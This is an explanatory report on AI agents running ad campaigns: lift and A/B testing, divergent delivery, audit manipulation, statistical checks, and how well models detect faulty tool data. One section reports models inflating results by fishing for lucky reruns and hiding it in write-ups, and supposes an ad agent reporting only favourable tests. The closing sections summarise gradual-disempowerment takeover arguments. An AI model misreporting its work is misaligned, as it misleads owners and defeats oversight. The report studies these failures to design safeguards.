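Ads on other search terms influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on frequent users whose purchases the ads did not affect. Blake and colleagues found that the average return was negative. eBay was already well known, so a little-known shoe shop may waste less of its budget this way. But the shop's ads to past visitors have the same weakness as eBay's ads to regular customers.

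An agent might try to estimate incremental sales without an experiment, by comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't. The difference in their purchase rates has two parts:

difference in purchase rates = effect of the ad + difference that would have existed without the ad

Suppose 3% of the people who saw the ad bought shoes, but 2.8% would have bought them anyway, and 1% of the people who didn't see it bought shoes. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 2 percentage points, ten times the true effect of 0.2. Statistical methods try to remove this error by comparing people who are alike in age, past behavior and so on. This is difficult because the platform chose who would see the ad using information that may not be available for the comparison.

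*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) checked such methods against 15 randomized experiments on Facebook in the United States. The methods overestimated how well the ads worked. In half the experiments, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

Better data did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with a larger set of Facebook experiments and more advanced methods. The table shows the typical true lift (the percentage increase that the ads caused) and the typical error in estimating it:

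| Outcome | Median true lift | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps toward a purchase | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps | 19% | 107 points |
| Late steps, such as the purchase itself | 6% | 62 points |

A campaign that actually added 6 sales to every 100 could therefore seem to add 68. Gordon and colleagues suggest that these methods may not work until platforms record details of individual auctions. The researchers had detailed data on individual users, but the shop's agent receives only totals, so the agent is unlikely to get close to the true figure by reasoning more carefully about the report.

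### What a lift test measures

A *lift test* measures incremental sales by withholding the ads from a random group of people. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how it works on Meta:

1. Meta randomly divides the eligible people into a test group and a control group.
2. Both groups go through the normal auctions. If the shop's ad wins the auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before it appears and shows the runner-up instead.
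3. Meta compares the purchases of everyone in the two groups, including people who never saw the ad and purchases that it would not have credited to the ad.

The algorithm still looks for likely buyers, but it does so in both groups, so its preferences can't create a difference between them.

Suppose the shop runs a one-week lift test on each of its campaigns, with test and control groups of equal size. If purchases arrive independently, the difference between the two groups' purchase counts has a standard error of about the square root of the counts' sum.

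| Campaign | Sales, test group | Sales, control group | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | 130 | 100 | 30 | 0 to 60 |
| Past visitors | 190 | 180 | 10 | −28 to 48 |

One week of results is too little to prove that the ads to past visitors sell any shoes, but it is enough to rule out the 100 sales in the attribution report, because the interval's upper limit is 48. The agent also can't yet be sure which campaign is better, because the gap between them is 20 sales with a standard error of 24.5. The gap would reach two standard errors after about six weeks of similar results.

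Meta calls a lift result "highly conclusive" when it calculates a probability above 90% that the ads added sales. By a rough calculation, the prospecting ads would pass this threshold after the first week, at about 98%, but the ads shown to past visitors would not, at about 70%. This threshold is low for an agent that tests constantly, because about one in ten campaigns with no effect would pass it by chance.

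The agent could use an occasional lift test to correct its everyday reports. In the example, 75% of the sales attributed to prospecting were incremental, compared with 10% of those attributed to past visitors. Multiplying each group's weekly attributed sales by its share gives a quick estimate of its incremental sales. These shares only hold while the campaigns stay much the same, so the agent needs a new test if it rewrites the ads or the platform starts reaching different people.

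### How an A/B test can pick the weaker ad

An A/B test on an ad platform compares two versions of a campaign and usually has no group that sees neither. Meta randomly decides which version each person may see, counts only attributed conversions, and picks the version most likely to have the lower cost per conversion. In a test between the shop's two campaigns, Meta would pick the ads to past visitors because they cost $10 per attributed sale, compared with $25 for the other campaign, and the result would appear to support the agent's mistake.

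A/B tests have another problem, even if the platform counts sales perfectly. Random assignment determines which ad a person *may* see, but the delivery algorithm still selects who actually sees it, and it targets a different audience for each ad. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that it can make the weaker ad win. In the paper's invented example, ads called Words and Numbers compete for two types of people, Poets and Quants, whom the algorithm can tell apart but the advertiser can't.

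| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants as a share of the people reached | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average lift if 57% of both audiences were Quants | 23 | 20 |

Words works better on Poets and also works better on Quants, yet Numbers wins the test by 24 to 20. It wins because Quants respond strongly to both ads and the algorithm showed Numbers to more of them. The result splits into an audience effect and a content effect:

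- Numbers reached 32 percentage points more Quants, and a Quant's response to that ad is 21 higher than a Poet's, which is worth 0.32 × 21 = 6.7 to Numbers.
- Words is better by 4 for Poets and by 2 for Quants, which for its own audience is worth 0.58 × 4 + 0.42 × 2 = 3.2 to Words.

The difference is Numbers' winning margin of about 3.5. A reversal like this needs two ads of nearly equal quality, groups that respond very differently, and an algorithm that gives the weaker ad more of the good responders. An agent that tests small changes of wording will often meet the first condition. It can't check the other two, because the report doesn't divide people into the types that the algorithm uses.

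Adding a control group for each ad would not prevent the reversal, because the figures in the table are already lifts. Each lift would be correct for the people its ad reached, but the ads would still reach different people. A charity ad can't stand in for "no ad" either, because the algorithm would find an audience for it too.

Braun and Schwartz came across the problem while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff in 2018. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram with the same intended audience and a control group for each ad. Over three weeks the ads reached 96,150 people, 50.2% of them women. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers. For two charity ads unrelated to city jobs, the shares were 57.0% and 50.8%. This behavior, which paired-ad audits use to expose skewed delivery, spoiled the comparison the recruiters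 wanted. The gender gaps were modest, and a simple reweighting could have corrected them. The team worried mainly about traits that Facebook uses but doesn't report.

### What Meta's records show

Burtch and colleagues could look at those hidden traits. In thousands of real tests, they compared the groups on 86 measures, including age, gender and number of friends. Most of the measures were among the 72 numbers that Meta's ad ranking system uses to summarize each person. For each measure, they divided the difference between the groups' averages by the measure's standard deviation and treated a result above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, a result of 0.2 is roughly the difference between an audience that is 55% women and one that is 45% women.

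| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Differences above 0.2 | 0.16% | 22% |
| Statistically significant differences | 5% | 25% |

Chance alone would produce the 5% in lift tests, so this is good evidence that Meta's randomization works. The imbalance in A/B tests is large, but part of it is deliberate because some advertisers use these tests to compare different audiences or budgets.

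To separate out the algorithm's part, Burtch and colleagues looked at tests in which both versions had the same optimization goal, and then at those that also had the same audience, budget and bids. The table gives the share of differences above 0.2:

| Goal | Same goal | Same goal, audience, budget and bids |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% |
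| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% |

Tests with matched audiences and budgets had much less imbalance only in awareness campaigns, which try to reach many people instead of finding those most likely to act. Identical settings therefore offer little protection to an agent that optimizes for clicks or purchases. The two columns contain different advertisers' tests, so they don't show exactly what would happen if one advertiser changed its settings.

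The strictest version of the advice is to optimize both ads for reach, give them the same audience, budget, bids and schedule, choose the placement by hand, use still images, and show each person the ad about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests came close to this, and none of their differences exceeded 0.2. In 17 older tests that met the same criteria, 2.8% of the differences did. A team member also ran a test this way, with five ads and more than 1.8 million impressions, and a sample of those impressions showed no difference above 0.2. The settings seem to work, but 21 tests are a small basis for a general rule.

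They also have a drawback for the shop, because they work by taking away most of the algorithm's choice of audience, which is largely what the shop pays Meta for. A clean comparison of two pictures would show how the broad audience of a reach campaign responds, not how the likely buyers targeted by the shop's sales campaign respond.

An agent can check part of the balance itself, because Meta reports age and gender. Burtch and colleagues found that hidden traits tended to be out of balance once the test statistic for any age group or gender exceeded 1.5. Suppose each picture reaches 5,000 people, of whom 52% are women for one and 50% for the other. The statistic is

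0.02 / √(0.51 × 0.49 × 2/5,000) = 2.0

The agent should distrust this comparison, even though a two-point gap looks harmless. A statistic below 1.5 would suggest balance but not guarantee it, and that threshold comes only from awareness campaigns.

### Whether divergent delivery is a fault

Burtch and colleagues call divergent delivery "intentional" rather than a flaw. They argue that an advertiser will run the winning ad through the same algorithm, so it needs to know how the ad and the algorithm perform together. Three of the five authors are full-time Meta employees who own stock in the company, and Burtch works for it part-time. These ties give them an interest in defending Meta's tools, but also let them measure the problem with data unavailable to outsiders.

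Their argument is sound for a narrow decision. If the shop is only choosing which ad to run on Meta next month, under the same settings, it should choose the one that scored 24. Braun and Schwartz accept that divergent delivery matters more for some purposes than for others. But they argue that a test can be less realistic than it looks. In an ordinary campaign, the algorithm might soon stop showing Numbers and show Words instead. A test forces it to keep delivering Numbers, so the algorithm looks for the people most likely to respond to that ad, which makes a reversal more likely.

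The result becomes misleading when the agent generalizes from it. "Customers prefer numbers to words" would be false in the example, but a language model that writes the shop's emails and manages its ads on several platforms could easily save that lesson in its notes and apply it everywhere.

### Choosing a test

Meta's connectors let an agent order both kinds of test, so it has to match the test to the question.

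| Question | A/B test | Lift test |
|---|---|---|
| Which version earns more attributed sales under this delivery? | Yes | No, it measures incremental sales |
| How many sales did the campaign add? | No | Yes, among the people it could reach |
| Which picture works better on the same people? | Roughly, with the strict settings | No, even with a separate test for each picture |
| Will the result hold on another platform? | Not reliably | Not reliably |

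People designed all the experiments described here. No published study seems to have tested whether a language model asked to improve sales would run a lift test without being told to. An agent under pressure to show quick results has a reason not to run one, because the test may take weeks and then show that a campaign added far fewer sales than expected.

Even a well-balanced test can only compare the outcomes it records. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) used Meta's A/B testing system to show about a million Facebook users posts from a racial justice organization with different comments underneath. They followed the advice on reducing divergent delivery by using equal budgets, simultaneous launches, a reach goal and one impression per person. They also ran the ads for several weeks, until nearly everyone in each area had seen them, and checked that the groups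 were balanced by age and gender.

Posts with hostile comments drew about 43% more reactions, comments and shares than posts with no comments. Their click rate was 15% higher, and their cost per click was correspondingly lower. An agent in charge of the organization's ads could correctly conclude from this test that it should leave hostile comments up. But in a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song found that similar comments reduced donations to the organization by 7.2%. Whether the organization gains overall depends on how much the extra website visitors are worth, which the A/B test did not measure.

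### The dispute over Shops ads

Tests and reports also depend on the platform recording sales correctly. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025) describes a complaint that Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, brought to a London employment tribunal. He worked on Shops ads, which lead to shops inside Facebook and Instagram. The complaint alleges that Meta overstated the return on these ads by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as sales revenue. Meta excluded these from the figures for its standard ads, and according to the complaint, Shops ads performed no better than standard ads once the figures were comparable. The complaint also alleges that Meta subsidized bids for Shops ads by up to 100% so that they won more auctions.

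Meta said that allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices "are without merit", in a statement quoted in Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'*. TipRanks' *Former Employee Accuses Meta of Misleading Advertisers* reports that Meta also said it had mentioned the subsidies publicly.

On August 20, 2025, a judge at the London Central Employment Tribunal refused to order Meta to take Purkayastha back while the case continued (*Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others*, 2025). The decision did not settle whether the figures were inflated. The official case page, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), lists no other decision, and no later ruling seems to be public. Meta has since moved shop checkouts to merchants' own websites, so the alleged method may no longer affect new reports.

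An error of this size could easily mislead an agent. Suppose $1,000 of standard ads brings in $3,000 of sales and $1,000 of Shops ads brings in $2,700. If the platform inflates the Shops ads figure by 18%, the report shows $3,186, and the agent moves money to Shops ads even though they perform worse. A lift test based on the same sales values would repeat the error, because random assignment doesn't correct the value recorded for each sale. The shop's own payment records would show the difference, since they list shipping and tax separately on each order.

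A subsidy is harder to detect. In the auction formula, a 100% subsidy would let a $5 bid compete as if it were $10. The additional sales would be real and would show up in both a lift test and the shop's bank account. But they would depend on the subsidy. If an agent had moved its budget to Shops ads, its results would fall when Meta withdrew the subsidy, and nothing in the agent's own instructions would explain the drop.

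## Whether the directing agent can detect misbehavior

An agent that directs an ad platform or a recommender can catch a problem only if four conditions hold. The data it can get must look different when the problem is present, and there must be enough data to rule out chance. The agent must then recognize what the data mean and tell its principal. A better language model may help the agent recognize and report a problem, but it can't make up for missing data.

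### Two optimizers with the same report

Suppose the shoe shop's job ad could run on either of two delivery algorithms, which produce these invented results in a week:

| | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Women in the audience | 52% | 52% |
| Clicks | 200 | 200 |
| Spending | $130 | $130 |
| Black people in the audience (not reported) | 25% | 10% |

Meta's reports leave out race, so the agent sees every row except the last. Let D be any rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm, including a language model's judgment. D depends only on the report. If both optimizers produce the same reports with the same probabilities, then

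P(D raises an alarm | A) = P(D raises an alarm | B)

A rule that correctly flags B 80% of the time will also wrongly flag A 80% of the time. The same is true of any model, however capable it is and however long it reasons.

If the reports differ a little, the agent can do slightly better than guessing:

P(alarm | B) − P(alarm | A) ≤ δ

Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two optimizers give to any set of possible reports. If δ is 0.1 and the agent accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, it can catch B at most 15% of the time from one report. Small differences add up over many independent reports, so the agent can overcome a small δ by waiting for more reports, unless δ is zero.

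Background knowledge doesn't solve this problem. The audits that found racial skew on Facebook may give a language model reason to suspect the same problem in the shop's ad, but they would give it equal reason to suspect A and B. That suspicion is still a useful reason to look for new evidence.

That evidence may already exist, since Meta's correction system for housing ads relied on estimates of people's race, but advertisers don't receive it. Someone can still run a paired-ad audit without the platform's help in areas where location reveals race. The region figures in Meta's report normally don't indicate race, but in this audit they differ between A and B.

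### Audits that a platform can anticipate

An experiment can distinguish two optimizers only if they respond to it differently. A platform that recognized an audit could behave well until the audit ended, and the agent would again be comparing identical reports.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that waits until an audit is over to switch models. The auditor sends example cases to the company's model, which approves or rejects each one, and estimates the gap between two groups' approval rates. The audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if the estimate is within ε of the gap for every model the company might switch to that would have given the auditor the same answers.

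Random sampling can fail this test. Suppose one group has 800 members, and the auditor checks 400 of them at random and finds 200 approvals. The estimate of 50% is probably accurate to within a few points. The company can then adopt a model that gives those 400 members the same answers and rejects the other 400, which cuts the group's approval rate to 25%.

Yan and Zhang's method keeps a list of every model that fits the answers so far. It chooses each question to minimize how many more it could need in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. The exact version takes too much computation to be practical, so they also give a faster version that needs somewhat more questions. Both require the auditor to know what family of models the company uses, and Meta doesn't give advertisers enough detail to know this.

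A company can also manipulate an audit while it is under way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) summarizes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for ads. According to this summary, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. As a result, the regulators' searches understated how many scam ads were on the platform.

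Very little cheating may be enough. Suppose a model's true gap between two groups is d, the auditor allows a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n_min cases in the audit. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company must change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers to pass. In an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each group, hiding one percentage point takes two changed answers.

The auditor can set a trap by including some cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it has put them to the company's public service. With k such cases in an audit of n, and m changed answers, the chance of catching the company is

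1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company can't tell a trap from an ordinary case. With 20 perfectly disguised traps, the auditor would catch two changes in 400 only about 10% of the time. It would catch 40 changes 88% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a protocol meant to force the company to change more answers. The company must answer a much larger set of cases, and cryptography lets the auditor collect some of the answers without the company learning which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. The protocol needs a regulator with the power to impose it, so the shoe shop's agent can't use it.

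The agent's best protection is to run tests that look like ordinary campaigns. Meta knows about every lift test because it carries them out, but a pair of job ads with different pictures looks like any other pair of campaigns. There seems to be no published evidence that Meta changes its delivery for advertisers' tests. However, a platform can change its algorithm during a study without intending to deceive anyone. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of polarization. The agent therefore needs to date its audit results and repeat the audits after a few months.

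### How much data a check needs

Once the right data exist, the agent needs enough of them. Statisticians plan for this with *power*, the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it is really there. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent observations. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

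| Shares to tell apart | Observations per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% women | 390 |
| 50% and 55% women | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% women | 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% women | 39,200 |
| 2.0% and 1.8% of clicks leading to a purchase | 73,100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as much data. In the tests of Meta's correction system, $20 bought about 1,500 impressions. At that price, a comparison that can detect a five-point gap costs about $42 for the two ads, and detecting a one-point gap costs about $1,050. These are minimum costs, because repeated impressions to the same person aren't independent observations.

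Purchases are harder to check because they are rare. The last row of the table shows a loss of one sale in ten, which would matter to the shop's owner. If the shop gets 500 clicks a day and splits them evenly between two versions of a campaign, the comparison takes almost ten months. A small advertiser's agent can therefore monitor an account closely for most of a year and still be unable to tell reliably whether a change like this did any harm.

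### Two hundred checks a week

Software can easily run many checks at once. Checking ten measures on each of twenty ad sets every week makes 200 weekly checks. At the 5% significance level, an average of about ten will raise an alarm each week when nothing is wrong. If the checks are independent, the chance of a week without any false alarms is about 1 in 28,000. Checks on the same ad set tend to raise false alarms together, so the alarms are more clustered, but their average number is the same.

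The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks. Each check must then be significant at the 0.025% level, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the week below 5%. But with 1,560 people per group, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting a five-point gap from 80% to about 19%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 4,000 people per group.

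Two other corrections start by sorting the checks by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing is wrong. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and raises alarms until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never catches less. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/200, finds the largest k for which the p-value is within its threshold, and raises an alarm for the first k checks. It allows more false alarms, but if the checks are independent, at most 5% of its alarms are false on average.

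Suppose these are the four smallest p-values out of 200, and the rest are much larger:

| p-value | Limit under Holm | Alarm? | Limit under Benjamini-Hochberg | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000250 | Yes | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 0.0004 | 0.000251 | No | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 0.0007 | 0.000253 | No | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 0.0040 | 0.000254 | No | 0.00100 | No |

Holm's method suits checks that trigger a disruptive action, such as pausing a campaign, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits checks that produce a list of things to look into. The agent can also repeat every failed check on new data and act only if it fails again. This cuts false alarms from ten a week to one every two weeks. However, the agent then acts on a real five-point gap 64% of the time, because the gap has to be detected twice.

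Checking one test repeatedly also raises the false-alarm rate. If the agent checks a running test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 19% instead of 5%. The agent should fix the end date in advance or require a p-value below about 1% at each check.

### Whether language models notice wrong data

Software can do all of this arithmetic, but an agent also has to notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. Researchers have tested this by secretly giving models faulty tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) had five models answer 300 arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned wrong results, such as 21 or 205 in place of 25. Models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. GPT-3.5, asked to reason step by step, got 46% right without a warning and 81% when the prompt warned that the tool could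 make mistakes.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. GPT-4 judged at least 91% of cases correctly under every prompt. But rejections fell sharply when the correct answer was above a million, and smaller models that had been warned began rejecting correct results too. In a second test, two models judged the output of a robot's vision and planning software. Their best F1 scores, which reflect both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 70 out of 100.

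A calculator is an easy case because the model can do the sum itself. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into longer tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. Six models ran 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. In some trials a tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

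| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The false-alarm rate in the last row matters as much as the other results. At that rate, an agent that reviewed 20 sound reports a week would raise about five false alarms, and its owner might soon stop reading its warnings. The wrong values rarely changed what the agents did in the end. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads can still change what it tells the user.

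Longer reasoning didn't help. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with related models that answer without long reasoning. The reasoning models detected problems 9 percentage points less often and changed their next step 10 points more often, and they recovered from faults about equally well. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, but their detection of wrong values stayed at about 60%. Sun and colleagues' warning had worked much better, perhaps because their models judged a single answer instead of continuing a plan.

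The closest test to the shoe shop's situation comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*. They took nine working e-commerce processes, replayed each up to a chosen point, and inserted either the correct value, a plausible wrong one or a visible failure. In one example of such an error, software labels a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then finished the job. The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest:

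| | Correct value | Plausible wrong value | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem | – | 21% to 34% | 47% to 59% |
| Completed the task correctly | 72% to 83% | 28% to 40% | 51% to 56% |

These detection rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted a model as noticing an error only if it also tried to fix it. Models noticed 34% of shifted numbers but only 10% to 12% of wrong categories, which look odd only to someone who remembers the context. A directing agent faces many wrong-category errors, such as a purchase credited to the wrong campaign.

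Even models that noticed an error often failed to correct it. Those that ran the tool again completed the task 66% of the time, compared with 39% for those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues then told three models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and ran the tools again more often, but the success rates of two rose only modestly, and Claude's didn't rise.

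In RITE, Zhang and colleagues designed the test so that calling the tool again could return the correct value. But if Meta's software counts shipping fees as sales, the shop's agent will get the same inflated figure however often it checks. For faults that persist, Zhang and colleagues suggest using independent sources or a human check.

Automatic checkers have different weaknesses. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that tests tool outputs against fixed rules. In tests with faults copied from real incidents, the software caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and required fields, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. It flagged 0.8% of about 53,000 recorded responses from public tools. Kraishan's agents flagged correct results far more often.

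Models do much better when finding errors is their only task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) gave models AI-written economics papers and a detailed list of possible errors. Early reasoning models caught about 30% of the errors in the papers. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in papers with a single error. Performance fell when a paper contained several errors, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to indicate when a person should take over.

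That result is compatible with the low rates in RITE, because an economics paper contains data, methods and conclusions that a reader can compare with each other, while RITE's models had another task to finish. It suggests that the shop should have a separate model look for errors instead of relying on the one that runs the ads. None of these experiments had a language model direct a learned ad or recommendation system, and none tested any of the strongest models of late 2026, so detection rates for today's best directing agents remain unknown.

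### Whether the agent will report what it finds

An agent that finds bad news may not report it. The research group Epoch AI observed this while testing whether models can invent a new way to train AI. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each and compared their methods with a human invention that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable's brought no improvement.

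Both models reported inflated results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their working notes showed they knew this would overstate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

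The shop's agent could do the same thing with ads. If it runs ten A/B tests on pairs of equally good pictures, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result. If it reported only a significant one, every number in the report would be correct. The owner couldn't find the fault by reading that report, but would see it immediately in a list of all ten tests.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one experiment. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model has cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents, and that the work showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript. These are research tasks, and there seems to be no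 comparable study of agents that report on ad accounts. But the pressure is similar, because an agent told to raise sales also reports whether it succeeded.

When Meta opened its accounts to agents, an ad buyer named David Herrmann asked whether an agent would flag Meta's bugs. PPC Land reported that a Meta employee replied that an agent that saw an ad reaching too few people or a drop in performance "could flag things to you". That answer covers bugs that make results look worse. An agent told to watch for drops has no reason to mention a bug that overstates sales, because it makes results look better.

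### A detection routine for the shoe shop

The probabilities of the four conditions multiply. Suppose a weekly check has an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in the job ad's audience. If the agent recognizes the result 59% of the time, as in Kraishan's trials with wrong values, and reports what it recognizes 90% of the time (an invented figure), the owner hears about the shift in only 42% of weeks. If ordinary software reads the figure and sends the alarm directly to the owner, the chance returns to 80%. The routine below therefore leaves as little as possible to the agent that runs the ads.

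| When | Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Software compares reported sales with the shop's payment records, and spending with the budget | Inflated sale values, broken tracking, overspending | Real sales that the ads didn't cause |
| Weekly | Software compares the age and gender of the current job ad's audience with those of the first version, which keeps running on a small fixed budget | Large shifts caused by the agent's revisions | Skew that both versions share, and any skew by race |
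| Weekly | A second language model searches the raw data for a written list of errors | Contradictions, missing job-ad labels, conclusions that the data don't support | A false figure that fits everything else |
| Every few months | A lift test | Credit for sales that would have happened anyway | Skewed audiences, and sale values that Meta records wrongly |
| Twice a year, unannounced | An outside auditor runs paired ads in areas where location reveals race | Racial skew in the ads tested | Skew in other ads, or after a later change to the algorithm |
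| Always | Software records every test and edit and sends the owner the full list | Repeated tests and omitted failures | Problems that no test measured |

Three pairs of $20 ads would give the outside auditor about 4,500 impressions per ad. That is enough to detect a gap of about three points if nearly all the impressions go to different people. The auditor also needs voter records that list race, which only some states provide.

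The owner should write down the measures, limits and end dates before a campaign starts and store them where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise the agent could choose a favorable measure after seeing the results. The weekly checks need Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, and a failed check should be repeated on new data before anyone acts on it. If the check fails again, the software should pause the ad and send the owner both sets of figures, with the agent's explanation attached separately.

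## The case that stacked optimizers could cause large-scale harm

The shoe shop's detection routine relies on checks from outside the two AI systems: the shop's payment records, an auditor, and an owner who can stop the ads. Some researchers worry about what will happen when optimizers take over those checks too. Their argument has four premises:

1. People hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize measurable proxies.
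2. Other optimizers take over the supervision of those systems, and they also work toward proxies.
3. Reports keep looking good while real results get worse, because people keep the systems that score well.
4. People lose the ability to notice the drift, or to reverse it once they notice.

If this happened throughout the economy and government, people could permanently lose control of their future.

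### Three versions of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it makes trial and error much more powerful. Police forces, for example, could make people feel safer by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures.

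For a while, people would fix such problems by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the systems became more complex, these repairs would also require trial and error toward some measurable goal. People might never reach a consensus that things had gone wrong. Christiano also describes a faster route to disaster, in which training produces systems that seek influence and score well because scoring well brings influence. Many of these systems could then fail together during a crisis.

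Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses on competition. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues no matter who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and someone else can take the lead without changing the destination. In one of Critch's stories, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they automate engineering first. Both end with automated companies that trade with each other, need nothing from people, and use up resources that people need to survive. In another version, countries with strict rules either fall behind economically or loosen their rules.

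*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, much as states that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens. People's loss of influence in one area could then spread to others, for example if companies used their profits from AI to lobby for weaker regulation.

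| | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI systems that pursue measurable goals or influence | Competition to produce more and faster | Institutions that no longer need people |
| Would it be enough if every AI system tried to do what its users intend? | It would address the main problem | No, because competition would continue | No, because institutions could still drift |
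| Outcome | Slow loss of influence, perhaps followed by sudden collapse | Extinction | Permanent loss of influence, perhaps extinction |

The main disagreement is over the middle row. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as its rivals, so it's unclear why competition would force it to act against them. Critch's stories don't settle this, because the companies in them have opaque objectives that came out of training, which makes them misaligned as well as competitive. A stronger case for the effect of competition alone would involve harm to outsiders, such as pollution, or a safety measure that slows a company down.

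### How a recommender can change its users

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by serving its users better or by changing them. Suppose half the readers of a news app are sports fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and the other half have mixed tastes, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 75%. If the app improved its accuracy for mixed readers to 70%, the average would rise to 80%. But if its recommendations turned mixed readers into sports fans, or drove them away, until sports fans made up 80% of readers, the average would rise to 84% without the predictions improving for either group.

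*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of change, in which a system's outputs alter its own future inputs. A recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for making readers more predictable next month, so the incentive to change them exists but is hidden from the recommender. The team tested whether adding a second optimizer above the first would reveal that incentive.

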